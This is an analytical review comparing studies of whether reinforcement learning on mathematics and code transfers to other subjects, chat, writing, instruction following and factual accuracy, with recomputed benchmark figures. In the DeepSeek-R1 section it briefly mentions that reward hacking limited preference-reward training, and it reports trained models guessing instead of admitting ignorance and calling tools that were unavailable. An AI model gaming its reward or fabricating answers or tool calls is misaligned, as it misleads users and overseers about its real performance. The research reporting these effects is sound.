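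Hu and colleagues call the last five benchmarks "unstructured" because the questions need background knowledge and judgement more than a fixed sequence of logical steps. All five still have answer keys. When the group later trained a model on questions of this kind, they rewarded answers whose text matched the stored answer. The study therefore compares kinds of reasoning and doesn't test essays, advice or other open-ended work.

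The average gain of 2.87 points depends on two of the 18 models. Both are programming models, and their scores on MBPP, a set of easy programming exercises, rose from 0.5% to 76.8% and from 5% to 81.7% after training. Without these two, the average change is about −0.2 points inside the training subject and about −3.7 outside it. Relative to their base models, 13 of the 18 models still did better inside their subject than outside it, but the typical model in this sample gained very little even inside its subject.

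A code model that fails nearly every beginner's exercise is probably not giving its answers in the expected form. The same problem seems to explain why another model's score on TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% after training on mathematics and code. Guessing would get about half of those questions right, so the trained model probably failed to give a recognisable answer most of the time. That is a nuisance for users, but it's weak evidence that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to read a table.

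Within these limits, training on either mathematics or code seemed to improve performance in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming, and models trained only on code gained 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. Models trained on either or both lost 0.27 points on the five knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues also report that models trained on knowledge questions gained 21.40 points in mathematics. That is hard to reconcile with their results for single models, because each of the two finance-trained models scored lower on three of the four mathematics benchmarks.

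### One small model trained three ways

The 18 models differ in their data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one subject, with the same GRPO settings.

They tested significance with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. It compares the odds of a correct answer before and after training within each benchmark, then pools the comparisons into a single odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means improvement.

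| Trained on | Mathematics | Programming | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Significant gain | Gain | Fall |
| Programming | Little or no gain | Significant gain | Significant fall |
| Knowledge questions | Significant gain | Little change | Significant fall |

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics (odds ratio 1.19) and lost 1.81 points elsewhere (odds ratio 0.93), both significant at the 5% level. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks outside each copy's training subject, none of the three copies improved significantly. The knowledge-trained copy got worse at knowledge questions, even though its reward on the training questions rose by 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects share no common method, so practice in one field doesn't help in another.

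The fall of 1.81 points looks much less general in the individual benchmark results. After training on mathematics, the model scored higher on 8 of the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, and the plain average of the 12 changes is about +0.5 points. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions, which makes the average negative. Scores fell by more than half a point on only two benchmarks, MedQA (a medical exam, down 2.8 points) and FinBench (finance, down 7.3 points). All three copies scored lower on FinBench after training, whatever their training subject.

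The significance test can't settle this because it accounts only for chance in the answers. Each copy comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result. The test also counts 16 attempts at one exam question as 16 separate questions.

A further run makes the main conclusion harder to support. Hu and colleagues trained a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, and both gains were significant. They count this as confirmation because the gap between the two figures is about five points for both models. But the Llama model gained accuracy outside mathematics, whereas the other model lost it. The Llama model's MedQA score also rose from 20.1% to 53.5% while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%, and nothing in the mathematics problems easily explains either change.

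Longer training did widen the gap. In a 1,200-step run on mathematics, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.74 points after 100 steps to 4.72 at the end, while the loss elsewhere grew from 0.31 to 1.47. Most of the widening came from the improvement in mathematics. The version of *Breaking Barriers* published at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, concludes that gains "generalize inconsistently", which fits these results, and "can vanish" where the reasoning differs.

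### The Transferability Index

In the more optimistic study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) audited over 20 open-weight reasoning models, then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw text predictor, on 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and others to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

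The tests come in three groups of four. The "other reasoning" group contains GPQA Diamond (science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists). The "non-reasoning" group contains CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in a conversation), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and HaluEval (spotting made-up content). A program can mark the answers to all of these tests.

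To measure how far the gains carried, Huan and colleagues first work out how much each score grew relative to its starting value, then average these relative gains within each group. For a group $G$ of $n$ benchmarks, the average is

$$\Delta_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i}{s_i} - 1\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is the base model's score on benchmark $i$ and $t_i$ is the trained model's. The Transferability Index of a group is its average relative gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

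$$\text{TI}_G = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_G}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}.$$

If mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and programming scores by 10%, the index for programming is 20. A negative index means that scores in the other group fell while mathematics scores rose.

Because the formula divides by the starting score, a benchmark where the base model did badly can outweigh all the others. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7% on ACPBench before reinforcement learning and 65.4% after, a relative gain of 511%. The next largest relative gain in that group is 37%. Recomputing the index from the published scores shows how much it depends on this test and, in the non-reasoning group, on CoQA, where the base model scored 10.0%.

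| Index recomputed from the scores | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, all four tests | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| Non-reasoning, all four tests | 29.3 | −41.2 |
| Non-reasoning, without CoQA | 4.6 | −37.4 |

Two values in the first row differ from the 79.6 and 68.6 that Huan and colleagues print. The 68.6 is probably a copying error, since it is also the imitation model's score on ACPBench. They also print an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

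The planning questions were multiple-choice, and the base model's 10.7% on ACPBench is less than guessing would earn even with nine options, so it was probably getting the format wrong. Both kinds of training raised the score to between 65% and 70%, as one would expect if the trained models had mainly learned to answer in the right format.

The index of 15 is also distorted, because the base model did badly on the two AIME exams in the mathematics group too, which inflates the denominator. Without those exams and ACPBench, the index for other reasoning is about 79. The index moves from 84 to 15 to 79 depending on which tests are included, so it is weak evidence of how far a skill has carried.

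The plain scores are more informative. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the mathematics average rose by 26 points. GPQA Diamond (science) rose by 15.1 points, LiveCodeBench (programming) by 10.9, HeadQA (healthcare exams) by 2.6 and IFEval (instruction following) by 0.8. This order resembles Sprague and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helped most on questions involving calculation.

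### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the contradiction comes from how the two groups calculate their averages. The model that Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics lost 1.81 points by their own measure. Under Huan and colleagues' formula, the same model has an index of about +82 for everything outside mathematics, leaving out one benchmark where the base model scored zero. Codeforces, a set of hard programming problems on which the score rose from 2.4% to 3.4%, contributes the most to that index. Without it, the index is about +22.

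The difference here comes more from weighting benchmarks equally than from using relative gains. When Hu and colleagues calculate relative gains but still weight by the number of questions, the result outside mathematics stays negative, at −3.16%. Neither weighting is neutral, because counting every question equally gives the most influence to the benchmark with the most questions, and counting every benchmark equally gives a test of 30 questions as much influence as a test of a thousand.

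The starting models differ too. Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned to reason at length by imitating R1, and it scored 84.2% on MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, before their training. It then gained only about 3 points in mathematics, so there was little new skill to carry elsewhere. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 60.4% on the same test and reached 87.8%. A raw text predictor like this can also gain by learning to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly, which would help on almost any exam. That kind of gain gives little evidence about whether competition mathematics teaches a model anything about medicine.

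The two groups also emphasise different comparisons. Hu and colleagues ask whether a trained model beats its base model outside the training subject. Huan and colleagues ask that too, but their headline result is that reinforcement learning carries over better than imitation does. Hu and colleagues trained no imitation models, so their experiment does not contradict this result.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

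Huan and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation is the more robust part of their work because it doesn't depend on a single benchmark. Their two main versions had similar averages in mathematics, 53.8% with reinforcement learning and 49.8% with imitation of worked reasoning. On the four non-reasoning tests, the base model averaged 45.7%, the reinforcement-learning model 53.2% and the imitation model 21.1%. The imitation model did worse than the base model on all four. It also lost 7.8 points on LiveCodeBench, where the reinforcement-learning model gained 10.9. The contrast between the two methods is stronger when ACPBench is left out.

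Huan and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' word choices. They asked both versions to write a resignation email, then counted the tokens whose rank among the likely next tokens differed from the base model's. Reinforcement learning changed the ranks of 14 tokens, and imitation changed 158. The tokens changed by imitation included "Wait" six times, as well as "Hmm" and "Alternatively", so the imitation model seems to have applied the habits of a mathematics solution to a short email.

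A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from text it has just written. The update only reweights those attempts, so it should change little else. Imitating stored solutions is off-policy. It raises the probability of text the model might never have written, and the changes can spread to unrelated prompts. Researchers call the resulting loss of older skills catastrophic forgetting.

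The 2026 ICML version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adopts this explanation and now attributes transfer to on-policy training, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If that's right, transfer doesn't depend on the right-or-wrong reward, and a supervised method could do as well if the model learned from its own attempts.

Related evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which a small model attempts questions and a stronger teacher model guides it on those attempts. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation on programming or science questions generally improved mathematics too, even without mathematics questions in the training. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. This supports the idea that on-policy training helps skills transfer between subjects, but the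 teacher could already do mathematics, so the small model may have picked up the teacher's skill rather than extended its own. Training on programming problems with a right-or-wrong reward has no teacher to supply that skill.

The contrast with imitation may be smaller than these results suggest. Huan and colleagues trained the imitation models with a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) 50 times as high as the one they used for reinforcement learning. Rates aren't directly comparable between the two methods, but a lower rate might have caused less forgetting. In their audit of existing models, every reinforcement-learning model started from a raw base model, whereas seven of the nine imitation models in the main comparison started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so their scores on tests like IFEval had further to fall.

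At 32 billion parameters, the contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation depends on which models are compared. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, has an index of 15.8 for other reasoning and −6.8 for non-reasoning tests. LIMO-32B, trained by imitation, has nearly the same indices, 16.8 and −6.7. But two other imitation models of that size, OpenThinker2-32B and S1.1-32B, have much lower non-reasoning indices, −24.5 and −36.8. Huan and colleagues also trained an imitation counterpart to General-Reasoner, a reinforcement-learning model with broader training data, from the same 14-billion-parameter base. The non-reasoning index was +38.9 for General-Reasoner and −56.6 for its imitation counterpart. So the advantage of reinforcement learning probably isn't just an effect of the starting model, but the audit includes too few reinforcement-learning models at 32 billion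 parameters, only one, to show how large the advantage is at that size.

Imitation doesn't always hold a model back, either. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to disprove false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and credits reinforcement learning with the transfer to ordinary mathematics exams. But the model's MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and then to 65% after reinforcement learning, so about four-fifths of the gain came before reinforcement learning began.

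### Which subjects need their own practice

Both of the 2025 studies mainly follow what happens after training on mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained on six subjects in turn and tested each result on all of them. They built a collection called Guru, with about 92,000 checkable examples from these domains:

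- mathematics, mostly competition problems
- code, marked by running tests
- university-level science, marked by a small model-based verifier
- logic, such as grid puzzles and the visual patterns of ARC-AGI
- simulation, where the model predicts what a program will output, or which input it received, without running it
- tabular questions, whose answers come from one or more tables

To test transfer, the researchers trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on one domain at a time, using 3,000 examples from each. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved clearly after training on other domains. Performance on logic, simulation and tabular questions improved little unless the training included problems of the same kind. The pattern was much the same at both sizes, except that the 32B model improved modestly on tabular questions after training on other domains.

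Difficulty also mattered within a subject. Scores on easier tests such as MATH-500 and HumanEval rose after training on almost anything, while scores on the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench rose much less. A benchmark average can therefore suggest wide transfer if enough of the questions are easy.

Cheng and colleagues think the difference between domains comes from early training. The text that Qwen models learned from contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on any subject may bring out knowledge the models already have. Logic puzzles with 10 objects and 5 attributes are much rarer on the internet, so a model has to train on them directly. The idea is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of each domain was in the early training text.

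Answer formats could explain part of it too. A logic puzzle in Guru earns a reward only if every element of a list is correct, whereas a mathematics problem needs one boxed expression. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this by training until accuracy levelled off and by using the same system prompt throughout. A model never trained to write out a complete grid may still lose marks for reasons unrelated to logic.

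Their comparison of finished models is less controlled, but the differences are large. On Zebra Puzzle, a grid-puzzle test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%, while two models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the 32-billion-parameter Guru model scored 50.6%, lower than the 55.7% scored by Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained mainly on mathematics. Heavy training in mathematics can evidently help more on a science exam than training on a broader mixture that contains some science.

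Cheng and colleagues found that the difficulty of mathematics problems affected how training on them carried over to programming. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on either a full range of problems or a selection of mostly hard ones. The hard selection raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 15.8% to 21.7%, but accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, was 9.2 points lower than with the full range. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps of training on the hard selection. Two developers could therefore both train on mathematics and get opposite results in programming, which may explain some of the inconsistency between studies.

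The practical remedy is to train on several subjects together. Cheng and colleagues found that training on an equal mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Each domain supplied the same 3,000 examples in both cases, so the mixture contained 18,000 in total. In the published version, they report that models trained on the full collection beat leading open models by an average of 7.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 7.8 at 32 billion across 17 tests.

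Training on a mixture of subjects worked less well for Hu and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 problems from each of three subjects, and it gained 1.91 points in programming but lost 3.62 in mathematics and 2.17 on knowledge questions. Distillation had already made their starting model strong in mathematics, so its score could fall further than a raw Qwen model's.

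### Later tests, and the lack of larger ones

*When Domains Interact* (2026) found the same division as Cheng and colleagues in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's MATH-500 score rose by about 20 points whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, though mathematics data helped most and puzzles least. Its GPQA score improved partly from training on other subjects, but its logic and puzzle scores needed training data from their own subjects. Because training on puzzles raised the mathematics score by about 20 points, most of that gain can't have come from learning mathematics.

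*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. It measures the accuracy that its theory guarantees instead of the raw score. Training on one subject improved on the base model's results in another in nine of twelve pairings. Mathematics was the best subject to train on, with a gain of 25.9 points on general reasoning. But it was the hardest to improve by training on other subjects, and training on SQL lowered it by 4 points, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found that mathematics gains easily from other training. Nobody has tested both sets of subjects on one model, so it's unclear whether the starting model, the subjects or the measure accounts for the difference.

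A replication on a much larger model would help most, since a bigger model has been trained on more of every subject and usually follows formats better from the start. None seems to have appeared by October 2026. The largest models in these controlled experiments are still those Cheng and colleagues trained in 2025, with 32 billion parameters, and several later studies use models with about 4 billion. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same families and saw no clear trend towards wider transfer as size increased, though one family, Fino, also switched its base model from Llama to Qwen3 between sizes.

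Yin and colleagues extended the comparison to subjects without checkable answers, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They found that training on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Performance on open-ended prompts, however, improved only when training used a reward model.

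## Do they carry to conversation and writing, where no program can mark the result?

Yin and colleagues varied prompts and rewards separately to find out which matters more for conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw text predictor with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each, using PPO with nearly identical settings.

Each copy's prompts came from one of three pools or a mixture of them. The mathematics pool contains competition problems, and the Web pool contains questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history. Every question in these two pools has a reference answer. The chat pool contains ordinary requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and has no reference answers.

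The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. The verifier is a matching rule for mathematics and, for the Web questions, a small language model that compares the final answer with the reference. The reward model needs no reference answer, so it works with any prompt. In the table below, "Math-RLVR" means 5,000 mathematics prompts with the verifier, and "Math-RM" the same prompts with the reward model.

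The last two columns measure conversation. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for response length. The AIME column averages scores on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
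| Math-RLVR | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math-RM | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web-RLVR | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web-RM | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat-RM | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

### Chat training helps mathematics more than the reverse

Chat training improved scores in mathematics and programming nearly as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Chat-RM came within a point of Math-RLVR on MATH-500 and HumanEval. It fell further behind on the harder AIME problems and on the MBPP programming exercises, where it scored 56.4% and Math-RLVR scored 61.1%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness, which would explain how training with it can improve mathematics scores without an answer key.

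Mathematics training carried over to conversation less well. As a share of the gain from chat training, its gain on AlpacaEval 2 was

$$\frac{29.9 - 4.3}{61.2 - 4.3} \approx 45\%.$$

The same calculation for Arena-Hard gives about 71%. The difference may come from the kinds of requests in each test. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) mentions that a later version of Arena-Hard has a high proportion of mathematics and coding requests.

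Changing the reward alone did little for conversation when the prompts were mathematics problems. Math-RM scored 4.4 points higher than Math-RLVR on AlpacaEval 2. The same change added 12.7 points on the Web questions, and switching from Web questions to chat prompts added another 13.4. Two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways a reader would care about, so the reward model provides little training signal there.

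More checkable questions don't seem to help either. General-Reasoner-4B trained on about 230,000 of the Web questions with the same verifier, 46 times as many prompts as Web-RLVR, and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. With chat prompts and a reward model, on the other hand, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000. (The larger sets also got more training steps, so this isn't purely an effect of data.)

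A developer can use both kinds of training, but the order matters. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave a MATH-500 score of 83.2, the best of any 4-billion-parameter run, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2 and left the Arena-Hard score about the same.

### How much of the gain is learning to reply at all?

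Qwen3-4B-Base continues text rather than being trained to chat, and it often fails to end its replies. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of its replies reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3.2% after Math-RLVR. If all the base model's cut-off replies lost, and would otherwise have done as well as the rest, fixing them would have raised its score from 26.5 to about 36. That gain is about a quarter of the improvement from mathematics training.

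The training curves suggest that learning to reply accounts for more than that. After one pass through the mathematics problems, Math-RLVR scored only 3.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.3% on HumanEval, below the base model on both. After five passes, it scored 27.2 and 81.1%. A model that has seen almost no programming problems doesn't learn that much Python from competition mathematics, so it most likely learned to give a complete answer in the expected form. Over the next ten passes, its average on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams rose from 11.9% to 16.0%, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 2.7 points. Chat-RM gained 18.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 over the same period.

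Yin and colleagues argue that the models did reason better, at least in mathematics. They sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all problems to about 20%, while format errors were rare even in the base model. But their count of reasoning errors included responses that repeated themselves endlessly or merely restated the problem, so some of the drop could come from the model no longer producing these.

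A better test starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Yin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and also repeated the main runs on a larger raw model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives the gain from Math-RLVR as a share of the gain from Chat-RM, calculated as above.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
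| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

For the Llama model, mathematics training added 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, both close to nothing. It also added only 3.2 points on MATH-500, so there was less improvement to carry over. Even so, the 45% and 71% probably come more from turning a text predictor into something that answers questions than from mathematics making a good assistant better. Chat training also matched mathematics training on the Llama model's MATH-500 score, but both gains were small, so the same doubt applies to whether chat training improves mathematics.

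### Language-model judges and human readers

Both conversation benchmarks use a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, as the judge, and it might favor the long, heavily formatted answers that reward models tend to encourage. Yin and colleagues checked this with a version of the Arena-Hard score that discounts length and formatting. Chat-RM still led Math-RLVR by 77.0 to 62.8, nearly as wide a gap as before. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge three of the models. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Chat-RM 21.9 and Math-RLVR 8.9, much lower scores than the original judge's, but in the same order.

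This makes the ranking more believable, but a second language model is not a human reader. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared model judges with human readers on short stories. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories, one from a reasoning model and one from an ordinary model, without knowing which was which. A panel of language models rated the same stories. The panel put the reasoning model ahead in 98.3% of pairs, but it received only 55.2% of the readers' votes. The researchers had chosen the panel because it agreed with human ratings of earlier stories, so ordinary validation had not caught the bias.

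Judge models may be especially poor at judging creativity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that every post-trained judge tested failed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was more creative, although the base models passed. Reward models and judge models may also share preferences that people don't have. If so, Yin and colleagues' results overstate chat training's lead over mathematics training.

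### Training with extended thinking

None of the runs by Yin and colleagues used extended thinking, which is how most people now use reasoning models. Bhaskar and colleagues fill part of this gap by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on chat prompts with a reward model, in matched pairs where only one model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks from 23.5 to 29.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 35.8 to 44.0 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Human evaluators also preferred a thinking model to its non-thinking counterpart. The effect on creative writing was smaller and less consistent. Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.3 points, while one of the Llama models lost 3.3.

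Long reasoning can therefore help conversation when the reward covers conversation. Bhaskar and colleagues also claim that reasoning learned through RLVR on mathematics doesn't generalise well to open-ended tasks. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because three of the four mathematics models they tested had learned by imitating stronger models' solutions. Huan and colleagues found that kind of training to be much worse for other skills than reinforcement learning.

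The fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, did learn by reinforcement learning from a raw Qwen2.5-7B. The fairest comparison is with the model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained from the same raw model, using chat prompts and a reward model. On WildBench, a test of real users' requests scored from −100 to 100, the mathematics model scored 4.9 and the chat-trained model 22.2. On creative writing they nearly tied, at 53.2 and 54.0, compared with 39.1 for the raw model. This looks much like the pattern in Yin and colleagues' results, where training on mathematics brings a raw model much closer to being a usable assistant, but helps less than training on conversation itself.

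### The same pattern in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* offers some evidence from a much larger model, since it gives scores after each stage of R1's training. The stages differ in many ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but one stage was almost entirely reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

| Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | IFEval | SimpleQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
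| A little supervised training | 59.0 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 28.2 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Broader supervised training | 78.1 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 30.1 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

In DeepSeek's training, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.7, but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. The last stage, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety, hardly changed the AIME score but raised AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

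We can't attribute all of that last jump to better conversation, because R1's training rewarded the kind of responses preferred by a judge much like the one that later scored it. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged using Arena-Hard's own prompt format.

### Stories and variety

The short-story study also tests writing directly. Its closest comparison for the effect of reasoning training is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Each model wrote a story for each of 20 premises, and the seven readers gave R1 42.9% of the votes. The 95% interval runs from 27% to 58%, so the readers may well have had no real preference. GPT-5 did somewhat better against GPT-4o, with 60.0% or 62.9% of the votes depending on how long it reasoned, but those intervals also include 50%. R1's training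 included rewards from preference models, so its failure to win is a little more surprising than it would be for a model trained only on mathematics.

Reinforcement learning might also make a model's writing more uniform, because it raises the probability of whatever earned a reward. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after every training stage. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning, using a model that turns text into numerical vectors.

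Most of the variety disappeared before reinforcement learning began. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, training it to imitate two stronger models removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Training on pairs of better and worse responses removed another 4%, and the final stage of RLVR restored 4%. In the version without long reasoning, RLVR removed 5%. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the variety.

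The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in stories. A judge model rated the finished reasoning model's stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but its 16 stories for a prompt amounted to only about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The RL-Zero models kept almost all the variety and won about half of their comparisons with the base model.

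This is weak evidence that RLVR doesn't affect writing, because the RL-Zero models hadn't improved much at mathematics either, and training that barely changed their arithmetic was unlikely to change their fiction. The models solved between 50% and 61% of a set of grade-school word problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

Other studies do find a narrowing. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, and the responses to a given prompt became more alike in wording, logic and meaning. *BODHI* (2026) compared RLVR models with distilled models from the same families. It sampled 128 continuations of each of 200 shared openings, and the RLVR models' continuations covered fewer distinct meanings. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Karouzos and colleagues compared only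 the final answers, without the reasoning, and a model can settle into one way of reasoning about a problem and still write different stories.

### Following instructions

Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to leave instruction following roughly where it was. R1's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, rose by 0.3 points during its reasoning stage. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 62.4 to 59.8 after it was trained to reason with tools. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) gives a harsher description, saying that training dulled its models' ability to follow instructions. It trained several Qwen2.5 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using imitation, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence. Reasoning improved, but none of these methods improved instruction following.

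Reasoning practice may still help a model learn other tasks later. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, added a stage of reinforcement learning on instructions after the stages for reasoning and code. IFEval rose by 4.0 points to 94.5, and IFBench, a similar test, rose by 14.0 to 77.8. The same stage produced smaller gains when it came straight after supervised training. If other groups can repeat this result, a test given immediately after RLVR would miss the part of its benefit that appears only after the model has trained on the new task.

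### Factual accuracy

The results on facts are more worrying, though less consistent. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) tested models on short factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters became less accurate after reinforcement learning alone, while four models that had both supervised training and reinforcement learning became more accurate. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites other work in which reinforcement learning often increased false statements even after supervised training.

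DeepSeek's scores don't fit the simple version of either account. The SimpleQA score rose by 10.4 points during R1's reasoning stage, and R1-Zero, which had no supervised training, scored 30.3, slightly above the finished R1. Supervised training accounts for R1's low scores, so which stage seems responsible for a low score depends a good deal on the training that came before it.

A clearer problem is that the usual reward never favors admitting ignorance over guessing. A guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average, which is at least as good as the 0 for "I don't know", however small $p$ is. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that models declined unanswerable questions less often after this kind of training. *The Reasoning Trap* similarly found that its model got better at using the tools it had, but also became far more likely to call tools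 that weren't available.

This fault, at least, is fairly easy to fix. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports that adding artificial, unanswerable mathematics problems to the training data restored much of the models' willingness to decline. A program can check a refusal as easily as a number, provided the training set includes questions where refusing is correct.

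## Do trained models solve problems that their base models cannot?

Much of the improvement described so far could come from models doing more reliably what they could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models and their trained versions hundreds of attempts at every problem. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and in most comparisons overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models find correct answers more often without giving them new ways of reasoning. Other researchers dispute this, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the question unresolved. Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

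### Hundreds of attempts per problem

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as base models. The trained versions came from the SimpleRLZoo project, which had trained these models with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to the 2024 AIME.

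Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. They had 128 attempts at each problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC23. Without worked examples, a base model scores lower on a single attempt because its replies are often badly formatted or make no sense. This matters much less over hundreds of attempts, when one well-formed correct reply is enough.

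On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models led at small $k$ and the base models passed them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as $k$ increased.

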